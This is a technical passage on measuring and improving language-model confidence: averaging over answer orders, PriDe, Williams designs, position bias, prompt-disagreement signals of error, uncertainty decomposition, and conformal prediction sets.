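The preference cancels separately for each question, so it doesn't have to be the same across questions. A model could favour A on history questions and D on chemistry questions, and averaging would still remove both preferences. The derivation does require the preference to stay the same when a question's options are reordered. If the preference for A depends on which options are next to each other, part of it can remain after averaging.

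In theory, then, the right method is to average the logarithms of the probabilities across option orders. But the plain mean can still give better probabilities if the model is overconfident, because it makes them less extreme.

This seems to happen in practice. *IJev* (2026) averages over 20 rounds of cyclic reordering and tests this with five models on five benchmarks. Its plain average had a lower ECE than another method that rotates the options in all 25 combinations of model and benchmark, and the lowest log loss of five methods in 24 of them. The logarithmic average was less well calibrated than the plain one, even where the two were about equally accurate. Weng and colleagues had also found that the plain average gave better probabilities for overconfident models when averaging over wordings.

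### PriDe, which estimates the letter preference once

Averaging over the cyclic orders of a four-option question takes four runs. Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe ("debiasing with prior estimation") to remove the model's letter preference with little more than one run per question. The prior is that preference written as a probability distribution over the letters.

1. Take a small share of the questions, for example 5%, and run the model on every cyclic order of each.
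2. For each of these questions, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the orders, then rescale. Every option has stood at every letter once, so the content adds the same amount to each letter and only the preference remains.
3. Average the resulting letter distributions over the sampled questions.
4. For every other question, run the model once, divide each letter's probability by the average preference for that letter, and rescale.

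With $P_k(i \mid q)$ for the probability of letter i under the k-th order of question q, steps 2 and 4 are

$$P_{\text{prior}}(i \mid q) \propto \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P_k(i \mid q)\Bigr), \qquad P_{\text{corrected}}(i \mid q) \propto \frac{P(i \mid q)}{\bar{P}_{\text{prior}}(i)}$$

In the two-option example, the log-odds of the letter A are 3 when it marks the first option and −1 + 2 = 1 when it marks the second. Their average, 2, is the letter preference. Subtracting it from the original 3 leaves the content log-odds of 1.

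PriDe relies on a stronger assumption than averaging does. It subtracts the same average preference from every question, so any difference between a question's own preference and that average remains. Suppose the preference for A adds 2 to the log-odds on average but 3 on a particular question. After the correction, an option with content log-odds of 1 gets log-odds of 2 (a probability of 0.88) when it is listed as A and 0 (a probability of 0.50) when it is listed as B. Averaging over both orders of that question would have removed the whole preference.

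Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them versions of Llama, Vicuna and Falcon. The table shows the average changes when the prompt contains no solved examples. The spread is again the standard deviation of accuracy across the possible letters of the correct answer.

| Benchmark and method | Runs per question | Change in spread | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science), all cyclic orders | 4 | −8.6 points | +5.7 points |
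| ARC-Challenge, PriDe with 5% of questions | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, all cyclic orders | 5 | −11.2 | +7.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, PriDe with 5% of questions | 1.2 | −6.9 | +1.7 |

PriDe achieved about two thirds of the reduction in spread that averaging over orders did, but less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy. A fixed letter preference therefore can't be the whole reason averaging helps. Averaging presumably also smooths out order effects that vary from question to question.

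The estimated preferences carried over reasonably well from one subject area to another, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. Unlike batch calibration's estimates, PriDe's aren't biased when C is the right answer unusually often, because PriDe moves every option through every letter.

In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) estimate a model's preference for certain answer positions from prompts that have no content. When they put the correct MMLU answers only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose, its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%.

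Like batch calibration, PriDe corrects a model's bias towards certain option letters but not its overconfidence. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy and spread but not ECE. They noticed that averaging over orders made the probabilities much flatter and changed even high-confidence answers, while PriDe mostly changed low-confidence ones.

### Four orders in two small models

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured how this flattening affects calibration. They tested two of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,200 four-option questions, 300 from each of four benchmarks, and they took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the four answer letters. They asked each question with its options in eight orders, the four rotations of the original list and the four of the reversed list.

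They also compressed the models by storing each weight in fewer than the usual 16 bits, mainly to test whether computing power is better used for precision or for running extra orders. In the table, each arrow goes from the result with a single order to the result with the mean probability over four cyclic orders.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, full precision | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.55 | 0.182 → 0.032 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
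| 1.7B, full precision | 0.91 → 0.80 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.240 → 0.084 | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| 0.6B, 4 bits | 0.68 → 0.39 | 0.35 → 0.48 | 0.332 → 0.087 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| 1.7B, 4 bits | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.284 → 0.086 | 0.75 → 0.78 |
| 0.6B, 3 bits | 0.77 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.514 → 0.054 | 0.50 → 0.52 |

At full precision, accuracy rose by 5.3 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger one. Calibration improved because confidence fell while accuracy rose. Higher accuracy accounted for about a third of the reduction in ECE for the smaller model and about a quarter for the larger one, and lower confidence accounted for the rest. In most of the experiments with paraphrases, accuracy barely changed, so only the fall in confidence could improve calibration.

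Averaging over two orders gave a large part of the improvement in accuracy, 3.5 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger. But two rotations of a four-option list don't put every option in every position, so they can't completely cancel a model's preference for certain letters.

Averaging over four orders changed the 4-bit version of the smaller model from badly overconfident to underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.391 and an accuracy of 0.477. Compression had given the model a very strong preference for the letter A, which it answered 78% of the time. In any one order, most of the probability went to whichever option stood at A. Averaging spread this probability almost evenly over the four options, with only a slight lead for the option that the content favoured.

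One question asks which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The 4-bit model chose A in all four orders, so it was right only in the one order where A was the correct answer. Averaged over the orders, the correct option, flashlights and extra batteries, had the highest probability, but only 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the runner-up. Khan and colleagues picked the example by a rule that required the single orders to do badly and the average to be right, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

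The 3-bit version's accuracy had fallen to about the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Averaging moved its confidence close to that level, so its ECE was 0.054, lower than the full-precision 1.7B model's 0.084. But its AUROC was only 0.52, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### What the cyclic orders miss

Averaging reduced the effect of order but did not eliminate it. Khan and colleagues compared the answer averaged over the four rotations of the original list with the answer averaged over the four rotations of the reversed list. At full precision, the two averaged answers disagreed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. Without averaging, answers from one order in each group disagreed on 42% and 28% of questions.

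Some of this disagreement comes from averaging probabilities instead of logarithms. Suppose a model is biased most toward the letter A and second most toward B. When a very implausible option is at A, the option at B gets most of the probability. In rotations of the original list, that is the option originally listed after the implausible one, while in rotations of the reversed list, it is the option originally listed before the implausible one. The two means can therefore differ even if the letter bias stays the same.

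Averaging logarithms would remove this effect entirely, but in the experiment it reduced the disagreement only slightly. For the 4-bit 0.6B model, the two averages disagreed on 31% of questions with the plain mean and 27% with the logarithmic mean. Most of the remaining disagreement must therefore come from something other than a fixed letter preference. The two methods were almost equally accurate.

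Any bias that remains after averaging over rotations likely comes from neighbouring options influencing each other. Rotating a list keeps most neighbours together. In the cyclic orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, option B comes directly after option A three times out of four, and A never comes directly after B. If an option looks better after a poor one, the average will still favour some options over others.

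A Williams design, which comes from experiments that give each subject several treatments in sequence, balances both the position of each option and which option it directly follows. For four options, this takes four runs, no more than balancing position alone. In the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, for example, each option appears once in each position and comes directly after each of the others once.

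Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, compared rotation with the Williams design on questions with six options, using six runs for each design. They measured the part of the Brier score due to order effects that remained after averaging. On two open frontier models from 2026, this part was 61.2% and 40.0% lower with the Williams design than with rotation, though the absolute reductions were small (0.0050 and 0.0083). On all seven models tested, the Williams design also made the chosen answer depend less on the order from which the averaging started. When the number of options is even, the Williams design needs no more runs than rotation, so it seems the better default. When the number is odd, it needs twice as many orders for the same balance.

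Yuan and Yuan also prove that a check using only the cyclic orders cannot detect the effects that remain after averaging over those orders. Ok and colleagues measured how much such a check misses by running models on all 24 orders of four options. The answer changed on 38% of questions across the cyclic orders and on 47% across all 24. Among questions with the same answer in all four cyclic orders, the answer changed on about one in ten within another balanced set of four orders.

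### How often answers change and where they land

A model's order effects can be large because many of its answers change with the order, or because the answers that change mostly switch to the same letter. Ok and colleagues show that a common measure of bias equals the product of these two quantities.

The measure starts by asking every question in all n cyclic orders and counting what share of all answers falls on each letter. A model that ignored order would choose each letter equally often. The pooled bias is the standard deviation of the actual shares across the letters. The flip rate here is the share of questions whose chosen option changes at least once across the orders, whereas Khan and colleagues counted pairs of orders. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among the changing questions alone. Then

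$$\text{pooled bias} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The proof takes only a few steps. If the model always picks the same option for a question, that option visits each letter once, so the question adds one answer to every letter. Such questions have perfectly even shares, u = 1/n for each letter. Write F for the flip rate and g for the letter shares of the changing questions. The overall shares are then

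$$f = (1 - F)\,u + F\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f - u = F\,(g - u)$$

Taking the standard deviation of both sides gives the identity. It holds for any set of orders that puts each option in each position equally often, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Two different models can have the same pooled bias. Suppose one model changes its answer on 40% of four-option questions when the options are reordered, and on those questions it chooses A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time. Another changes its answer on 10% of questions, and on those it chooses A 85% of the time and each other letter 5% of the time. Both choose A in 31% of all answers and have a pooled bias of 0.035. The first model would gain more from combining orders, because more of its answers depend on order. Correcting the letter preference would remove most of the second model's bias.

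Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95 over all pairs of model and benchmark. This is partly arithmetic, since a model whose answer changes with the option order must be wrong in at least one order, and a very accurate model is rarely wrong. The correlation was still −0.88 on four-option benchmarks where accuracy was low enough for this limit not to matter. Skew correlated much more weakly with accuracy (−0.33) and mostly followed the letter preference that PriDe estimates.

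The researchers then compared two remedies, PriDe and a method that runs a question with its options in a given order and again in reverse. The second method multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so this is equivalent to averaging each option's log probability over two prompts.

Reversing a four-option list swaps A with D and B with C, so combining the two orders cancels only some letter preferences. A steady decline from A to D, such as 3, 1, −1, −3, disappears because the preferences for each option's two letters add up to zero. A preference for the outer letters over the inner ones, such as 1, −1, −1, 1, remains in full. On average, about half of the models' letter preference, measured by its standard deviation, was of the kind that remains. Combining all four rotations would have cancelled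 any fixed preference.

The table shows average changes for benchmarks with at least three answer options. The accuracy range is the largest difference in accuracy between placing every correct answer at one letter and placing them all at another. It was 16.7 points without any remedy.

| Remedy | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy range | Accuracy | Consistently wrong questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
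| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and its reverse | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and its reverse | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe reduced the skew but didn't change the flip rate, while combining an order with its reverse mainly reduced the flip rate. Both roughly halved the accuracy range, so looking only at that range would hide the difference between them. Using both together worked best.

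The last column covers consistently wrong questions, those for which the model picks the same wrong option in every cyclic order. Combining each order with its reverse raised the share of such questions by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. The model stopped changing its answer on about 16% of questions, and on about two in five of these it settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of those cases, the wrong option had already been the model's most frequent choice across the orders, so combining orders made its typical answer more consistent, as the theory of averaging predicts.

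### Position bias in current models

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that a model's score on a multiple-choice test could depend heavily on the position of the correct answer. Llama 30B scored 68.2% on MMLU when the correct answer was always option A and 41.2% when it was always option D. GPT-3.5 ranged from 60.9% to 74.2% across positions.

In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues repeated this kind of test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using newer models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. The table gives the gap in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst position for the correct answer. The models answered either directly or after being told to think step by step. None had its built-in reasoning mode switched on.

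| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Model size was only loosely related to position bias when models answered directly, although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less of it. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a wider gap than the 8-billion-parameter one, and the gap for DeepSeek-V4 was five times that for DeepSeek-V3.2. Thinking step by step reduced the bias more reliably, and no model in the table had a gap above 5.1 points when it did so.

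The gaps also depend on what else is in the prompt. When models answered directly, adding five solved examples raised the gap to 56.9 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The bias was often larger in languages other than English, even with step-by-step thinking. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English, while DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages tested.

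Li and colleagues describe models with reasoning mode on as almost immune to position bias, but they tested only two, both from DeepSeek. Reasoning mode made DeepSeek-V3.2 more even across positions. DeepSeek-V4 was already nearly even when it worked step by step without that mode, so turning it on could improve little.

Individual answers can also change when accuracy is the same across positions, because reordering may turn as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Ok and colleagues therefore looked at individual answers from three recent OpenAI models, using 535 MMLU questions and a one-letter reply. They also asked the questions twice in one of the orders, because commercial models can give different answers to an unchanged prompt.

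| Model | Questions whose answer changed across four orders | Disagreement between two runs of the same order | Disagreement between two different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as asking again in the same order. Order had a clear effect of its own only for GPT-6 Luna, and even there most of the disagreement would have occurred without reordering. Without this comparison, a flip rate of 34% would look like severe order sensitivity.

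For models like these, averaging over four orders would probably work much like running one prompt four times. It could still improve calibration by smoothing out random variation, but changing the order would add little. Neither Ok and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this, because they measured answers and not confidence. Khan and colleagues found large reductions in ECE, but in models with fewer than two billion parameters that answered without reasoning, where order matters most.

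## Disagreement between prompts as a warning of error

Answers that change with the wording of a question are wrong more often than answers that stay the same. But the amount of disagreement usually adds little information beyond the mean probability, which already moves towards 0.5 when prompts contradict each other. For open-ended answers, studies conflict on whether rewording a question reveals more than asking it again. No measure of disagreement can detect an error that the model makes under every wording.

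### Four measures

Suppose we ask a model the same question with K different prompts. The simplest measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the K probabilities the model gives to an answer.

Agreement is the share of prompts that lead to the most common answer. It needs no probabilities, so it works with any model. But as Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues point out in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, it ignores every answer except the most common one. If six of ten prompts lead to nitrogen, agreement is 0.6 whether the other four all lead to oxygen or to four different gases.

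The entropy of the mean measures how evenly the mean probabilities spread over the possible answers:

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{y} \bar{p}(y) \ln \bar{p}(y)$$

It is zero if one answer has all the probability. For a yes-or-no question it peaks at 0.693, when both answers have 0.5.

This entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

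The within-prompt part is the average entropy of the prompts' predictions. The between-prompt part is the average divergence of those predictions from their mean, and it is zero only if all the prompts give the same probabilities. With equal weights, it is also the lower bound that Tonolini and colleagues derived for the prompts' average avoidable error.

The table applies the measures to four sets of prompts for a yes-or-no question.

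| Probabilities of "yes" | Standard deviation | Agreement | Entropy of the mean | Within prompts | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.50 | 0 | tie | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.49 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.25 | 67% | 0.562 | 0.399 | 0.163 |
| All 0.95 | 0 | 100% | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

### Two ways to reach a mean of 0.5

The top two rows have the same mean, but they suggest different problems. If every prompt gives 0.50, the wording makes no difference. The model may lack the relevant knowledge, or the event may really be a toss-up. A user who wants a better answer has to try something other than rewording the prompt.

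If half the prompts give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the answer depends on the wording. Some rewordings may have changed the meaning, so that the model answered two different questions correctly, or the model may be reacting to a familiar phrase in some of the prompts. Reading the prompts is a good first step in finding the cause.

The two situations also differ in how much averaging helps. With the split prompts, a user who picked one at random would have an expected log loss of 2.31, and averaging the prompts' probabilities cuts this to 0.69. If all the prompts give 0.50, averaging changes nothing.

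But the two rows are equivalent for deciding whether to trust the answer. If the mean is calibrated, the answer is right half the time in both.

The mean limits what dispersion can add as a warning, because the variance of probabilities with mean $\bar{p}$ can't exceed $\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p})$. A standard deviation of 0.4, for example, requires a mean between 0.2 and 0.8. Strong disagreement therefore always keeps the mean away from 0 and 1, but prompts can also agree on an uncertain probability. Suppose every prompt yields a probability of 0.55 for one question, while for another, half the prompts yield 0.70 and the rest yield 1.00. Only the second question shows any dispersion, but its mean is 0.85, so it is probably the safer one to answer.

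### Why "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are misleading labels

Researchers often call the between-prompt part epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and the within-prompt part aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the event itself, as with the roll of a die. Cox and colleagues use both labels for paraphrased prompts.

The labels come from a setting in which the model's weights vary, not the prompt. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the formal version to work by Depeweg and colleagues in 2018. Training data leave some doubt about the right weights, so one averages over many plausible settings. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the labels make sense there because each setting of the weights is a complete hypothesis about how outcomes depend on inputs. Fixing one hypothesis removes the doubt about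 which is right, so any remaining uncertainty counts as chance.

Fixing a prompt does not remove a model's ignorance in this way. Suppose a model has learned nothing about an obscure poet and gives each of four possible birth years a probability of 0.25 under every wording. The split counts all of this uncertainty as "aleatoric", or due to chance, even though the poet's birth year is a fact that someone could look up in a library.

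The "epistemic" label can also be wrong. Asked for the population of Georgia, a model may answer for the US state under one wording and for the country under another. It may have learned both figures, and the disagreement comes from the ambiguous question. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) uses disagreement between answers to rewrites of a question to detect such ambiguity. When the answers disagree, the method shows them to the model and prompts it to choose one. This also improved answers to questions that people had judged unambiguous, because the model's answers to many of those were unstable too. Disagreement alone therefore can't show whether the question is ambiguous or the model is unstable.

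The entropy split has critics even in its original setting. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, identify several incoherencies in the two measures and question whether total uncertainty is a sum of two such parts at all. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes that the between-member part does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. It uses a split of the variance instead, which for each answer reads

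$$\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(1 - p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - \bar{p})^2$$

when prompts take the place of weights. The last term is the amount by which averaging lowers the Brier score, so this version has a direct practical meaning. It does nothing about the poet's birth year, however, which still lands entirely in the "aleatoric" part. Cox and colleagues also offer the names "paraphrase uncertainty" and "sampling uncertainty", which are more accurate because they describe only where the variation appears.

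### Agreement on fixed answers

*Strength in Numbers* (Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze, 2023) was an early test of agreement across prompts as a measure of confidence. It used ten sets of multiple-choice questions and three models, T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3. People wrote some of the prompts, and a language model generated more to make the measure finer-grained. Agreement was better calibrated than the log probability of the answer to a single prompt.

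Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, repeated the comparison with 12 newer open models. For every ordered pair of variables in six published causal graphs, they asked whether the first directly causes the second, and compared the answers with the graphs. They asked each question in five prompt styles. One gave only the variables' names, another added definitions, and the other three asked for brief reasoning, supplied solved examples, or did both.

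The table compares four sources of confidence. Small models have 4 to 14 billion parameters and large ones 31 to 72 billion.

| Confidence | Small: AUROC | Small: Brier score | Large: AUROC | Large: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across prompts | 0.661 | 0.176 | 0.772 | 0.127 |
| Agreement across models | 0.692 | 0.149 | 0.704 | 0.139 |
| Token probabilities | 0.611 | 0.354 | 0.582 | 0.346 |
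| Stated percentage | 0.358 | 0.364 | 0.448 | 0.320 |

Agreement did better than either kind of single-prompt confidence, but Kumar and colleagues found no statistically significant differences after correcting for multiple comparisons. Their test could hardly have found any, because with only six graphs the smallest p-value it can produce is 2/64, or about 0.031. Correcting for the six possible comparisons among four methods raises this to 0.1875, which is the lowest value they report. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence against agreement.

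A bigger problem is that the comparison scores different answers. Agreement is scored on the majority answer, and for large models these answers were 82% accurate, compared with 62% for the answers chosen by token probability. Some of the better Brier score must therefore come from better answers. The five prompt styles also differ in the information they provide, so an answer that is the same across all of them has stayed the same when definitions and examples were added, as well as when the wording changed. Because Kumar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, some of the disagreement was random and would have appeared without any change of prompt.

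### Dispersion as a reason to abstain

The evidence from Weng and colleagues is cleaner, because their 15 prompts for labelling inputs as safe or unsafe differ only in wording and in what may follow the label. They sorted the inputs by the standard deviation of the 15 probabilities and compared the most variable tenth with the least variable tenth. In all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, labels were wrong more often in the most variable tenth, with an average error rate of 49% compared with 23% in the least variable tenth.

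Part of this gap is unavoidable, because when there are only two possible labels and the prompts disagree, some of the answers must be wrong. If six prompts produce "safe" and nine produce "unsafe", at least six of the 15 answers are wrong. In the most variable tenth, an average of 38% of prompts disagreed with the majority, so the error rate had to be at least 38%.

The majority label was also less reliable on the most variable inputs. The two rates together imply that it was wrong for roughly 44% of them and 20% of the least variable ones, if lopsided votes count for more than close ones. So high dispersion is a sign of errors that a vote would not fix. The pattern also held within the five prompts that allowed only a label, so different output instructions can't explain it.

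A signal can correlate with errors and still be a poor guide to which inputs to leave unanswered. Weng and colleagues tested this. They took the label from the mean probability, ranked the inputs by an uncertainty signal, and discarded the most uncertain ones. The signals were the standard deviation, the entropy of the mean, and the margin (distance from 0.5) of the probability from one prompt chosen with labelled data. The table shows in how many of the 14 cases each signal left the fewest errors.

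| Share of inputs kept | Standard deviation | Entropy of the mean | Single-prompt margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 95% | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Average over 90–100% | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Average over 50–100% | 2 | 11 | 1 |

The entropy of the mean was best most often in every row. Its lead was largest when the range included discarding up to half the inputs, and modest when the user could discard only a few. Weng and colleagues also ranked the signals by the log loss and ECE of the remaining inputs. The single-prompt margin was usually best for ECE, and the standard deviation was never the sole leader on any measure.

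The variance limit explains much of this. When probabilities vary widely across prompts, their mean is near the middle, so the entropy of the mean is high too. The entropy is also high when every prompt gives a probability near the middle, but the standard deviation is then low. A user who already has the mean probability therefore doesn't need a separate dispersion score to decide when to abstain. Dispersion is more useful to someone who runs a single prompt and wants to find inputs whose label depends on the prompt's exact wording.

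### More wordings or more samples for open answers

When answers are free text, users usually sample several and see how much they vary. This gives some warning of error even without rewording the prompt. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models as agents that take several steps to answer a question, ten times on identical inputs. Accuracy was 82–87% when the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% when they followed four or more. Such consistency measures detected failures with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78.

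To test whether a new wording reveals more than another sample from the old one, Cox and colleagues fixed the total at 12 samples per question and varied the number of paraphrases they were split across. They used GPT-3.5 and two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The base version was trained only to continue text, while the chat version was trained further on human feedback.

Free-text answers need a measure of spread that accounts for similar meanings. Cox and colleagues represented each answer as a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar numbers, and added up the variances of those numbers. The sum splits into variance within paraphrases and variance between them. They measured how well low total variance identified correct answers, repeating each experiment five times. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ).

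| Paraphrases × samples each | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, NQ | Llama 2 chat, TriviaQA | Llama 2 chat, NQ | Llama 2 base, TriviaQA | Llama 2 base, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.681 | 0.875 | 0.778 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 | 0.818 | 0.711 | 0.878 | 0.783 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 | 0.828 | 0.716 | 0.881 | 0.781 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.729 | 0.881 | 0.779 |
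| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 | 0.836 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.779 |

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, taking three samples from each of four paraphrases gave an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.835 for 12 samples from one prompt. One sample from each of six paraphrases still gave 0.849. The chat version of Llama 2 gained four to five points with six paraphrases. The base version gained less than one, but its answers to a single wording were already more informative than the chat version's answers to six.

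Cox and colleagues also tried adding irrelevant tokens to the question and changing the system instructions, but each improved the ranking less than paraphrasing did. Raising the temperature also improved the ranking, but it lowered accuracy.

The gain did not depend on counting the disagreement between paraphrases. In the 4 × 3 design on TriviaQA, the variance within paraphrases alone had an AUROC of 0.869, almost the same as that of the total variance and much better than that of 12 samples from one prompt. Apparently one wording may happen to make the model unusually consistent or erratic, and averaging over several gives a more typical figure.

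The measure of spread also matters. With ordinary entropy, which treats every distinct answer as a separate category, paraphrasing still helped on TriviaQA (0.774 to 0.801 in the 4 × 3 design), but on Natural Questions entropy was barely better than chance with or without paraphrasing.

These models are several generations old, and the results concern ranking, not calibration.

### The prompt-sensitivity ratio

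Cox and colleagues concluded from the table that training on human feedback makes a model more sensitive to wording. They supported this with a second measure, the share of the total variance that lies between paraphrases:

$$\rho = \frac{U_{\text{between}} + \epsilon}{U_{\text{total}} + 2\epsilon}$$

The small constant ε, set to 0.0001, prevents division by zero when all the answers are the same.

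Even if wording has no effect on a model's answers, the ratio will be above zero, because averages of a few random samples differ by chance. The variance of an average of n samples is 1/n of the variance of one sample, so with n samples per paraphrase, the ratio for such a model is about 1/n. Only the excess over 1/n suggests sensitivity to wording.

| Design | Baseline | Base, TriviaQA | Chat, TriviaQA | Base, NQ | Chat, NQ |
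|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 0.167 | 0.340 | 0.380 | 0.255 | 0.321 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.500 | 0.528 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.546 |

The chat version has the higher ratio in every column, but ε creates a problem. If all 12 answers to a question are identical, both variances are zero and the ratio becomes ε/2ε, or 0.5, as if half the variation came from wording. In the 2 × 6 design this is far above the baseline, so a model that gives identical answers more often looks more sensitive to wording.

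The 6 × 2 design avoids this distortion because its baseline is also 0.5. There the chat version leads by only 0.007 and 0.012, compared with 0.040 and 0.066 in the 2 × 6 design. If wording accounted for the chat version's excess on TriviaQA in the 2 × 6 design, its ratio in the 6 × 2 design should be about 0.63, but it is 0.535. Much of the difference between the two versions probably reflects how often they give identical answers. The AUROC results don't have this flaw and are better evidence that paraphrasing helped the chat version more.

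### A larger study in which paraphrasing did worse

In August 2026, Wu, Jiang and Aragam reported the opposite result on a broader set of models and tasks in *Is This Your Final Answer?*. They compared ways to estimate confidence with 16 models on six benchmarks. On all six benchmarks, agreement across paraphrases had a lower AUROC and a higher ECE than agreement among repeated answers to an unchanged prompt.

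Their own method, cross-contextual consistency, puts a neutral sentence before the unchanged question. For example, an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. The method samples 30 answers with the original prompt and 30 with added sentences, then scores how similar the two distributions of answers are, with 1 meaning identical. The table gives averages over the 16 models.

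| Benchmark | AUROC: same prompt | AUROC: paraphrases | AUROC: added sentence | ECE: same prompt | ECE: paraphrases | ECE: added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 | 0.224 | 0.271 | 0.189 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.072 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 | 0.382 | 0.406 | 0.338 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 | 0.225 | 0.249 | 0.160 |
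| HumanEval (code) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.131 | 0.165 | 0.110 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 | 0.393 | 0.411 | 0.166 |

Paraphrasing scored lower than resampling every time, though only by one to three points of AUROC. Wu and colleagues attribute this to changes of meaning. The language model that writes the paraphrases may alter a question slightly, and the answers then differ even though the model being tested could answer the original correctly. Putting a neutral sentence before the question leaves its wording intact, which may be why that method worked better.

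This could also help explain the conflict with Cox and colleagues. They compared paraphrasing with a baseline that resampled one randomly chosen paraphrase, so a bad paraphrase could weaken the baseline too. Resampling the original question avoids that problem, which makes it a harder baseline to beat. The two studies also scored agreement differently and used different models, and nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time. Wu and colleagues' study covers far more models and tasks, so its result should carry more weight for current use. But paraphrasing may have performed poorly because of the particular paraphrases used, since careful rewording by hand need not change the meaning.

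The advantage of the added-sentence method is also hard to interpret. Its score uses 60 answers per question, so some of the advantage may come from extra sampling if the other methods used fewer. The score also measures how much the answers shift between two conditions, not uncertainty itself. A model that splits evenly between two answers both with and without the added sentence would in principle score a perfect 1, although it could be right at most half the time. In practice, two sets of 30 answers from such a model would differ somewhat by chance, so the score probably captures part of this uncertainty.

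### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

A model can also express doubt by giving a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction produces such sets and guarantees how often they contain the right answer. The basic method for 90% coverage has three steps.

1. For each question in a labelled calibration set, compute a score, such as one minus the probability of the correct answer.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed, with a small adjustment for the size of the set.
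3. For a new question, include every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee holds if the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions. It still holds when the probabilities are poor, but the sets are larger.

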